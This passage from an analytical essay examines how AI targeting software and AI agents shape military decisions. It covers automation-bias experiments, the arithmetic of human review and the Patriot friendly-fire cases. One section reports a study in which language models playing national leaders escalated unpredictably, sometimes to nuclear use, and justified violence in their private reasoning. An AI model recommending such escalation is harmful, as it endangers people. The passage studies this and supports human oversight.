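Suppose that without the software, the officer would have watched the road all evening and never noticed the orchard. It could then seem that the software chose the truck and the officer merely went along. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan worries about this kind of influence. She writes that AI shapes which information gets priority, which options look most credible and how much time people have for independent judgment, so it may already have affected the decision before anyone formally authorises a strike.

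A counterfactual test would catch that influence, but it would also catch far too much else. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. People would have missed almost anything software finds in that much imagery. CSIS also reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. If that comparison is right, about nine in ten of those strikes would not have happened that day without the software. Many might also not have happened without tanker aircraft, which played no part in choosing the targets.

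The test is also too narrow. If the officer would have ordered the strike anyway, the countdown didn't change the outcome, so the default counts as harmless advice. A ship's gun in automatic mode also counts as harmless advice if it shoots only at missiles the crew would have shot at.

In practice, nobody can observe what an officer would have done without the software. Greipl notes that these systems often steer people without their noticing, so asking the officer may not help. Experimenters can compare people who receive advice with people who don't, but the result is an average and doesn't show who chose this truck. The meaning of "without it" also matters, because the alternative to a ranked list could be a human analyst's list, a rival program's list or no list at all, and the officer might have chosen differently in each case.

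### Whether the person could have refused

The remaining test looks at the officer's position. Blanchard and Bruun say that efforts to reduce the risks of decision support must concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. If they can't, the approval is nominal. The lack of time, information or authority is each enough to make it so:

- Time: an officer has the full video but eight seconds to watch it.
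- Information: an officer has all afternoon, but only a red box and a confidence score to look at.
- Authority: a lieutenant watches for an hour and sees irrigation pipe, but only a colonel may take a target off the list, and the last lieutenant who kept calling the colonel now has another job.

Marijan would add training and institutional support. Training matters because an officer who has never learned how often the labels are wrong may not recognise the information needed to refuse, even when all of it is on the screen.

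Approval is nominal when the officer could not have recognised and stopped a wrong recommendation. Frequent agreement does not show this, because a careful officer will also agree with software that is nearly always right. An officer who has the video, the time and the authority to stop a strike, but approves it out of habit, may be showing automation bias. That approval is careless rather than nominal, because the decision was still the officer's to make. The distinction matters for blame and also for remedies, since giving officers more time helps only those who would use it.

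This test works better than the others for the recommended strike. The recommendation is advice if the officer has an hour to review the video, but not if the officer has only eight seconds and a red box on a screen. The test also shows what is wrong with the ranked list, because staff can reject entries they have time to examine but can't reject the low ranking of entries they never reach.

The refusal test works less well when a strike goes ahead by default. Suppose an officer has an hour to cancel a strike, with the video, a lawyer and a free hand to do so. By the refusal test this is better than approving a strike in twenty seconds, and in some respects it is. But silence is a poor sign of consent, since the strike will go ahead even if the officer never saw the message. The test also has no natural threshold. Ten minutes may be plenty for a tank in a desert but far too little for a house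 in a town. And because the answer depends on how busy the staff are, the same product can pass one day and fail the next, which makes the test awkward for anyone who has to certify a product before buying it.

| Test | Image label | Ranked target list | Single recommended strike | Default that runs unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the last step | Advice | Advice | Advice, even with eight seconds to approve | Decision |
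| What the output contains | Unclear: depends on what orders permit against a launcher | Unclear: an order of priority is partly a recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation, with no difference from the column before |
| Whether the person would have chosen otherwise | Decision, if nobody would have noticed the truck | Usually decision | Unclear: nobody can observe it | Advice, if the officer would have approved anyway |
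| Whether the person could refuse | Advice, if the officer can check the video | Advice for the entries staff examine, decision for the rest | Depends on time, information and authority | Arguably advice with an hour's notice, decision with eight seconds |

The last-step and refusal tests work best together. A person should have to act before anything fires, and should have been able to decline. This would rule out the countdown, however long it is, and the approve button that gives a person eight seconds to decide. It would still not address what the software left off the screen.

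### Gathering information as a series of choices

A person or a machine has to choose what information to collect, discard and put first, and where to send the next sensor. Each choice affects what an officer can later approve, yet supporters of an advisory limit generally treat gathering information as harmless.

The first step is collecting data. CSIS cites the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, a number that has since grown. If nobody has connected a source, perhaps a register of recently opened schools, the system cannot use it to check the others.

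The system then has to discard most of the material. A detector might show only the objects it rates at least 70 per cent likely to be launchers. If the threshold were lower, staff would have to look through many more farm trucks, and if it were higher, the system would leave out more real launchers. An engineer may have chosen the figure months earlier, for a different country. Relying on people was hardly better. CSIS reports that in Iraq and Afghanistan nobody reviewed any of the footage from some drones that filmed around the clock. Software at least applies a consistent rule, though it may miss the same sort of thing every time.

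Ranking directs people's attention. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee how Maven began. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and the engineers thought models could sift the feeds and "tip and queue" the analysts whenever an object of interest appeared. This helps tired analysts, but it also means that the model determines where they look, and an object it doesn't flag gets little of anyone's time.

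Sending a sensor somewhere is the clearest case where gathering information is itself an action. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe a system that their company, the defence contractor Scale AI, is developing. When a low-quality sensor picks up an anomaly, the system would instantly assign a better one to investigate. They are promoting their own company's work, but the idea is sensible because a second look can correct the first.

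When software sends a camera to watch one place, however, it may leave another unwatched. Suppose that a drone is watching an orchard to see whether farm workers return at dusk. A sensor detects a radio burst in the next valley, and the software sends the drone there. At 18:40 the officer's screen shows "no civilians observed", which is accurate, but no sensor was watching the orchard. The officer has ten minutes, full authority and all the information the system holds, and approves the strike. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but in this case a scheduling program determined how much verification the orchard would get.

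Treating every such choice as a use of force would be excessive, because moving a camera, unlike dropping a bomb, is reversible. Requiring approval for each movement of each sensor would also make the sensors useless. Still, the officer in the orchard case could have asked for another look if the screen had shown when a camera last pointed there.

### Agents that task other software

The Pentagon now wants software to link these choices together. An AI agent is a program that carries out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, whereas an ordinary language model mostly reads and produces text. Airbus (2026), which develops such tools for armed forces, says that developers split a complex task into smaller pieces and give each to a specialised agent.

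On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to use AI agents in battle management and targeting. The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It also says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

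Other descriptions fit that assurance less well. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses include predictive targeting, and people are meant to stay in "supervisory roles", which sounds more like a human on the loop than in it. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes a project that goes beyond advice, from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, another name for the targeting cycle.

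Besides Palantir, the Pentagon named a smaller company, Lumbra, as a supplier of "orchestration", meaning software that assigns tasks to other software and assembles the results. In its product listing, *Nebula*, Lumbra promises to connect any model, agent, tool or data source. The press release does not explain how the agents in the network will task one another, but Palantir has shown something similar. CSIS describes a March 2026 demonstration in which detections from drone sensors went into Maven and an agent recommended possible next steps based on them, although the detections were themselves another program's guesses.

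In an invented case, an agent that monitors radio traffic detects a burst near the orchard and queries an imagery agent, which finds a truck. Another agent matches the truck to last night's radar tracks, another estimates how many people live nearby, and another looks up which aircraft are in range. The officer then sees three ways to strike the truck. If each of the five steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. Real errors are seldom independent. A later agent might catch an earlier mistake, or it might build on it and make it look better supported. An officer shown three ways to strike may also not think of watching for another hour, because no agent was set up to suggest it.

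Whether such a network "selects" targets depends on the test. By the last-step test it does not, and the press release is accurate. But the agents have to pick a few options out of everything they scanned, and a commander who receives those options can't easily tell what the agents left out.

According to Lumbra's listing, every agent action has a full audit trail and human oversight. That is plausible if oversight means that someone can read the log afterwards, but if a person must approve each action, options could hardly reach a commander within seconds. The number of agents also matters. Stanley testified in May that the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform had already put more than 60,000 agents into use, for example to look up statutes and give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports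 that a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme admitted that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

The same article presents two views of how far to trust agents. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, argues that a language model can do only so much computation for each piece of text it produces, so it must go wrong on tasks that need more. This argument is weaker for agents that pass the hard calculation to an ordinary program. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, says he has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and he worries more about a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

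Speed does not have to reduce the time for review. If agents cut the preparation of a strike from a day to a minute, an officer could take an hour to check it and the force would still be far ahead. Forces' use of the time saved has so far been less encouraging. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks and with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said in the same statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours, so the seconds presumably describe only part of the process. He was defending his programme before the legislators who oversee it, but the figures he chose to present were about volume and speed.

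The line may also move as people come to trust the agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes how Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank's command handles this in cyber operations, where the stakes differ from those of an air strike. For each task, his staff ask whether the agent may do it alone or whether it is "still something a human should check". For now a person stays in the loop on every task, and agents are to gain autonomy gradually as they prove themselves. This is a reasonable way to introduce a machine, provided the human checks are good. If the checkers approve nearly everything, their approvals will look like evidence that the agent no longer needs checking.

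### The arithmetic of review

The value of a human check depends on how many recommendations arrive, how many are wrong, and how well reviewers can tell which. The numbers in the following example are invented, but its scale of a thousand recommendations a day is realistic. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, says in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the American military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them.

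Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 100 of them are wrong. The reviewers approve 80 of the wrong ones and reject 18, or 2 per cent, of the 900 right ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 962 | 38 | 1,000 |

Of the 962 strikes that go ahead, 80 are wrong, or 8.3 per cent. Without any review the figure would be 10 per cent. The general formula is

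$$\text{share of approved strikes that are wrong} = \frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)(1-r)}$$

where *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* is the wrong-advice acceptance rate and *r* is the share of right recommendations that reviewers reject. Here *w* is 0.1, *a* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.02.

Review lowers the share of wrong strikes only if reviewers approve wrong recommendations less often than right ones, that is, if *a* is smaller than 1 − *r*. A reviewer who rejected a tenth of all recommendations at random would look stricter than the reviewers in the example, who reject under 4 per cent. Yet 90 of the 900 strikes that reviewer approved would be wrong, or 10 per cent, the same share as without review. A force's rejection rate therefore does not show that its reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

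Reviewing a thousand recommendations a day at 20 seconds each, a figure that also appears in press accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza, takes 5.6 hours, which one person can do in a shift. At 10 minutes each, it takes 167 hours, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than two thousand. The workload in those exercises may have been quite different from a thousand recommendations a day. Still, reviewing that many at 10 minutes each would take more people than such a cell has, and much of the software's appeal is that the cell can be small.

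Quick review is useful even though it lowers the share of wrong strikes only from 10 per cent to 8.3. The reviewers in the example prevent 20 wrong strikes a day with 5.6 hours of work, or about 17 minutes for each one. If spending ten minutes per case cut their acceptance of wrong recommendations from 80 per cent to 30, and they still rejected 2 per cent of the right ones, the share of wrong strikes would fall to 3.3 per cent. Preventing each of the 50 additional wrong strikes would take a little over three more hours of work, which seems justified if people live at the wrong address. Experiments would have to show whether longer review really has this effect, and a force with only minutes to act may not have time for it.

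If better software gets only 10 of the 1,000 daily recommendations wrong, reviewers who behave as before will stop 2 wrong strikes a day and block about 20 right ones. Commanders would then see mostly mistaken rejections and might well want to drop the review, even though 8 wrong strikes a day would still be getting through.

The formula leaves out a lot. It counts bombing an empty barn and bombing a full school as one wrong strike each. It treats the acceptance rate as fixed, although the nine-hundredth case of the day probably gets less attention than the ninth. It also treats each recommendation as simply right or wrong, although a target that is correct at noon may have a family beside it by evening. Finally, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong, which may be impossible after a strike.

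The formula leaves out errors of omission. If the software fails to flag a hundred real launchers, or fails to mark a clinic beside one it did flag, reviewers see nothing on the screen to reject. Staff can find these omissions only by searching beyond what the software shows them, and reviewers who spend the whole shift on a thousand recommendations have little time for that.

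## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The worked example assumed that reviewers approve 80 per cent of a machine's wrong recommendations. Psychologists have measured comparable rates among students, pilots, doctors and cadets, and found values from under a tenth to well over half. Much of that spread seems to come from how the experiments were designed, especially whether participants could do the task unaided and whether they made up their own minds before seeing the advice.

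### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

In the best-known early experiment, from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether a machine that helps people monitor a cockpit also makes them worse at monitoring it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction, which the instruments contradicted, on another six.

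Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated how many events it announced. When the experimenters asked them afterwards, they guessed 81 per cent on average, but the actual figure was 94 per cent. A notice on a targeting screen saying that the software may be wrong would therefore probably not do much by itself. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though a correlation can't show which came first.

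Professional pilots also made this mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert display falsely showed an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

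A second person did not help either. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs whose co-pilots were also responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs followed as many wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the students who flew alone. A force that requires two signatures for a strike therefore can't assume it has halved the errors. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and nobody asked them for a separate verdict. Two officers who each examine the video without knowing the other's answer might do better.

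Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the aided students got about 83 right and the unaided students got 72. On the 12 events where the aid failed, the aided students got about 6 right and the unaided students got nearly all of them. The aid therefore increased the number of correct responses by an average of about 0.13 for each event it handled properly and reduced it by about 0.52 for each failure. At those rates, the aid would improve the total as long as it failed on fewer than one event in five.

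That calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If mistakes on events where the machine failed did five times as much harm as other mistakes, the aid would be worth having only if it failed on fewer than about one event in twenty. The calculation also assumes that people rely on an aid equally however often it fails, which is doubtful.

Later reviews found a similar balance in other fields. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) report that decision aids mostly improve performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the aids introduce.

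Researchers in aviation and engineering had mostly thought that people over-rely on machines only when they have several things to do at once, as Skitka's students did. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined 40 studies and found over-reliance in single tasks too, typically where people had to diagnose a problem and the machine's answer was hard to check. The officer looking at the truck in the orchard is in much the same position, having to work out what is under the tarpaulin with a label that takes effort to check. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few of the studies tested whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group.

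Kahn and colleagues also quote the review's finding that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They infer that more accurate software makes automation bias more likely. The finding only partly supports this inference, because it compares steady accuracy with changing accuracy. A plausible explanation for the finding is that someone who has recently seen the machine fail has a reason to keep checking it.

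If so, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers approve depends partly on how often the software is wrong. Suppose better software cuts wrong recommendations from 100 a day to 10, and the reviewers, who now hardly ever see an error, approve 95 per cent of the wrong ones instead of 80. Wrong strikes fall from 80 a day to 9.5, but the reviewers now prevent only one every two days. Nearly all the protection comes from the software, and if an enemy learns how to fool it, the reviewers are poorly prepared to notice.

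### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Most of this research concerned civilian work, but in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to identify whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback on their answers, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

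In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change their answer. The text described the adviser either as having had extensive testing and training or as still undergoing it. By design, the advice was right about half the time.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted their first answer in only about half of those rounds. Participants therefore gave way in between 23 and 46 per cent of the rounds in which the advice contradicted them.

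Horowitz and Kahn studied how this depends on what people know about AI. They expected people with no knowledge of AI to distrust it, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it about right. They drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate their grasp of it. As they expected, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI to 25 per cent for those in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

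People were also more willing to follow an adviser described as having extensive training. When both kinds of adviser had that training, people followed the human more often than the AI, but when both were still learning, they followed the AI more often. Perhaps people expect a half-trained analyst to be worse than half-trained software. Participants who did well in practice were also less likely to change their answers. With AI advice, those with a perfect practice score switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got nothing right.

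These results show what makes people defer to a machine, but they are weaker evidence that people defer too much. The switching rate counts switches to the right answer, which are good use of advice, together with switches to the wrong one. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training, and the participants couldn't know that this adviser was also no better than chance.

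Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this job in reality and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. When Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later tested that assumption, the results cast doubt on it.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder ones a feature of the aircraft was entirely hidden and nobody could check the advice.

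| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow right AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Modelled chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a difference too large to put down to chance. But 3.9 per cent is a share of all the rounds counted, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The useful figure for a commander is how often people follow the machine when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model that used only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in it. The estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4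 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

Even 8.3 per cent understates how many wrong recommendations the cadets would have approved. If a cadet mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI then makes the same mistake, the cadet keeps the answer. This doesn't count as automation bias, but in a real air-defence post the friendly aircraft could be shot down. The cadets misidentified 23 per cent of the aircraft in the practice rounds. If they did about as well in the test, they would have agreed with the AI in roughly three out of ten rounds in which it was wrong. The civilians misidentified 48 per cent in practice, which by the same reasoning gives roughly six out of ten. Both estimates are rough and probably low, because the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing.

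The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45 per cent of all rounds is about 90 per cent of the rounds with right advice. Taken literally, this would mean that almost nobody accepted a correction.

A more likely explanation is that the counts include rounds in which the participant had the right answer, learned that the AI agreed, and sensibly kept it. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round contained AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Counting only contradictions should have left about half of these, but the paper reports 516. The civilian total is also close to the number expected if no rounds with AI advice were excluded.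 If the counts do include rounds in which the AI agreed, the 45 per cent is weak evidence of aversion and doesn't support the paper's conclusion that both groups were more prone to aversion than to bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' better results to military education, including courses on AI, but say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. In the statistical model, however, none of background in AI, trust in it or practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about being a West Point cadet in 2025 made a difference, but the model does not show what. The cadets were volunteers, about 45 per cent of those invited, and received a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in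 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does not matter, because identifying aircraft takes no technical knowledge and most people still know little about AI. They may be right, but experience of chatbots that make confident mistakes could easily have made young people in 2025 warier of any machine.

Two smaller results are encouraging. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, whereas the comparable civilians hardly responded to the difference. An armed force would want its officers to rely more on a better-tested adviser. Neither group treated the AI and the human analyst significantly differently. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague who sounds qualified, in which case replacing the software with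 a human analyst would not remove that deference.

Other researchers have asked soldiers what they think of AI. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets in 2024. In 2025 Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in the US military, which randomly varied the features of hypothetical cases to see which ones changed respondents' judgements. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the soldiers trusted AI in theory but held a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". These beliefs are reassuring, but soldiers may not act on them. The pilots in the simulator also believed that they shouldn't shut down an engine because of a single alert, yet they did so.

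### Judging before or after seeing the advice

The cadets did much better than Skitka's students, who followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions. This may be partly because each cadet looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation, while the students got the instruction when they were still busy flying. An officer in a targeting cell normally sees the red box on the truck before forming any opinion of the truck.

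Researchers have used the cadets' order in medicine too. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a 2014 study in which clinicians wrote prescriptions for 20 hypothetical patients, then saw simulated advice that could be right or wrong, and decided whether to change anything. The advice improved their accuracy in 13.1 per cent of cases. Because participants decide before they see the advice, this kind of experiment can measure whether advice changes an opinion but not whether it would have stopped them from forming one.

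Radiologists given suggestions as they read mammograms did far worse than the cadets, although they were qualified professionals doing their own job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 per cent to 20. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82 per cent to 46.

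Experience only partly protected the radiologists, which counts against the hope that good officers will notice when software is wrong. The comparison with the cadets is imperfect, however, because the radiologists had seen the product get ten cases right in a row, while the cadets had only a one-sentence description to suggest that their adviser was reliable. Rating a mammogram is also harder than matching a wing shape to a guide, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people rely more on a machine when its answers are hard to check.

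In the earlier example, software makes a hundred wrong recommendations a day. Reviewers who approved 8.3 per cent of them would let about 8 wrong strikes through. If the rough estimate of three in ten is closer to what the cadets would have approved, about 30 would get through. Reviewers who behaved like Skitka's students would let 65 through. None of these groups was reviewing targets, so the figures do not predict what a real cell would do, but they suggest that how a force presents advice could matter as much as who reviews it.

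The task in the cadet experiment was probably easier than reviewing real targets. Nobody would die if a cadet was wrong, no superior was waiting for an approval, and the survey took about 12 minutes, so the cadets did not have to review hundreds of cases in a day. They were also students who had not yet served as officers.

The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and participants did not learn after each round whether it had been right. They therefore had no chance to get used to a machine that almost never fails, the situation in which the earlier reviews found the most unquestioned errors. Real stakes, however, might make officers more careful. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose.

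The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both kinds of error in medicine in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They found that when prescribing software was wrong, its users overlooked dangerous prescriptions it had failed to flag and also acted on false alerts. The cadets' good results therefore do not show whether they would notice an unmarked clinic next to a marked launcher.

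### Language models in simulated crises

Experimenters can measure automation bias in aircraft identification because they can check whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Automation bias is hard to define when a leader in a crisis asks a language model whether to mobilise the reserves. If war follows, nobody may ever know whether a different choice would have prevented it. Researchers have therefore studied whether the advice itself leans towards escalation, meaning steps that make a conflict more intense or more dangerous.

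Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models play national leaders. Each simulation had eight imaginary nations, all run by copies of the same model. The nations had goals and histories loosely based on real countries, and some wanted to overturn the existing order while others wanted to keep it. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements and diplomatic visits to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model then described the consequences. Some simulations started with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no conflict. The researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

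The study tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated in some form, and most did so even in games that began peacefully. The nations tended to get into arms races, and sudden jumps in violence were hard to predict. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models wrote out their private reasoning before they acted, and some justified violence by the need to deter an opponent or to strike first.

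The unpredictability of a system's advice may matter more to a government than how hawkish the advice is on average. Staff can learn to discount advice that is always somewhat hawkish, but it is harder to allow for a system that recommends trade talks for nine days and an attack on the tenth.

No human players took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. Calling advice escalatory implies a comparison, most naturally with what experienced officials would do in the same game. Rivera and colleagues cite older research by Emery, who found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use than games run by people. Emery suggested that this was because computer models fail to account for the non-material harms of war. In 2024 Max Lamparth, who also worked on Rivera's study, and his colleagues compared human experts with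 language models in war games and reported differences in behaviour.

The set-up may also have encouraged escalation. Because one model ran all eight nations, they would all share its habits. If it tended to answer an arms purchase with a larger one, for example, each purchase would tend to prompt a larger one in return. A real adviser would face opponents who think differently from it. Rivera and colleagues caution that details of their prompts probably affected the results, and that the results do not strongly indicate how such models would behave in general.

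Kenneth Payne's more recent *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places frontier models, the most capable available, in simulated nuclear crises and describes their reasoning as sophisticated. This is relevant progress because weak reasoning might have explained some of the older models' erratic behaviour. But a model can reason well about a crisis and still recommend escalation. Human strategists spent much of the Cold War using sophisticated reasoning to work out when it would make sense to use nuclear weapons first.

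*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests how frontier models behave in scenarios about the spread of nuclear weapons, efforts to prevent that spread, and arms control, as well as escalation. This variety is useful because a model tested only at the worst point of a crisis has few chances to show restraint. A government might also want an adviser to be firm in some settings and cautious in others, for example firm in a negotiation over inspections and cautious once missiles are on alert.

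### When a person receives the model's advice

In all these simulations, every choice the model made took effect. Under an advisory limit, the model would only make recommendations, which a person could reject. Rivera and colleagues consider this use more likely and apparently safer. They also warn that leaders dealing with a vast amount of information may come to rely on the model and carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would effectively leave the model in charge.

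How much a model's lean matters depends on how often people give way to it. Let *p* be the share of days on which a leader would choose a dangerous step without advice, *q* the share on which the model recommends one, and *s* the share of disagreements in which the leader adopts the model's view. If the leader is as ready to be talked out of a dangerous step as into one, then

$$\text{share of days with a dangerous step} = (1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

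Suppose the leader alone would take a dangerous step on 1 per cent of days, the model recommends one on 5 per cent, and the leader gives way in a fifth of disagreements. The share of days with a dangerous step rises from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such step over a 14-day crisis rises from about 13 per cent to about 22 per cent. A leader who overrules the model in four-fifths of disagreements would not seem to be rubber-stamping its advice, but the risk still grows by more than half.

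Under the same formula, a cautious model could make a crisis safer. If *q* is smaller than *p*, advice lowers the risk, and a leader who ignores it shows something like algorithm aversion. People who want to keep language models out of crisis rooms therefore need evidence that the models favour riskier choices than the people they would advise.

The assumption that leaders defer equally to advice to strike and advice to wait may be wrong. People blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, so a president might reject advice to strike more readily, which would reduce the effect of a hawkish model. The formula also leaves out which options the model offers. If it offers three responses, all military, a leader may pick the mildest and feel that she has overruled the machine.

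Simulations in which models play alone can provide estimates of *q* but not of *s*. There is some evidence from medicine that professionals defer to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. Unlike a physician, a head of government has ministers, generals and diplomats who will argue with the advice, though several of them may have consulted the same model.

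To measure *s* in a crisis, researchers could run one war game with many human players, give some a hawkish model as an adviser, some a cautious one and some none, and compare what they do. The players would ideally be people who might hold such jobs, but these people are few and have little time, whereas a researcher can run thousands of games between models overnight.

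## Accidents in which crews trusted or overruled automated weapons

Unlike people in experiments, air-defence crews have to worry that a missile will hit them if they respond too slowly. After some crews shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators reconstructed what the machines had shown, what the crews had believed and how long they had to decide.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, eleven days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total.

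The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a battery's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired because they believed a missile was coming at them.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry. ARI gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, citing John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army. The British figure deserves more weight because it comes from the inquiry itself. ARI wants Congress to require a minimum of five seconds for human decisions, but if the British figure is right, that rule would not have saved the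 Tornado.

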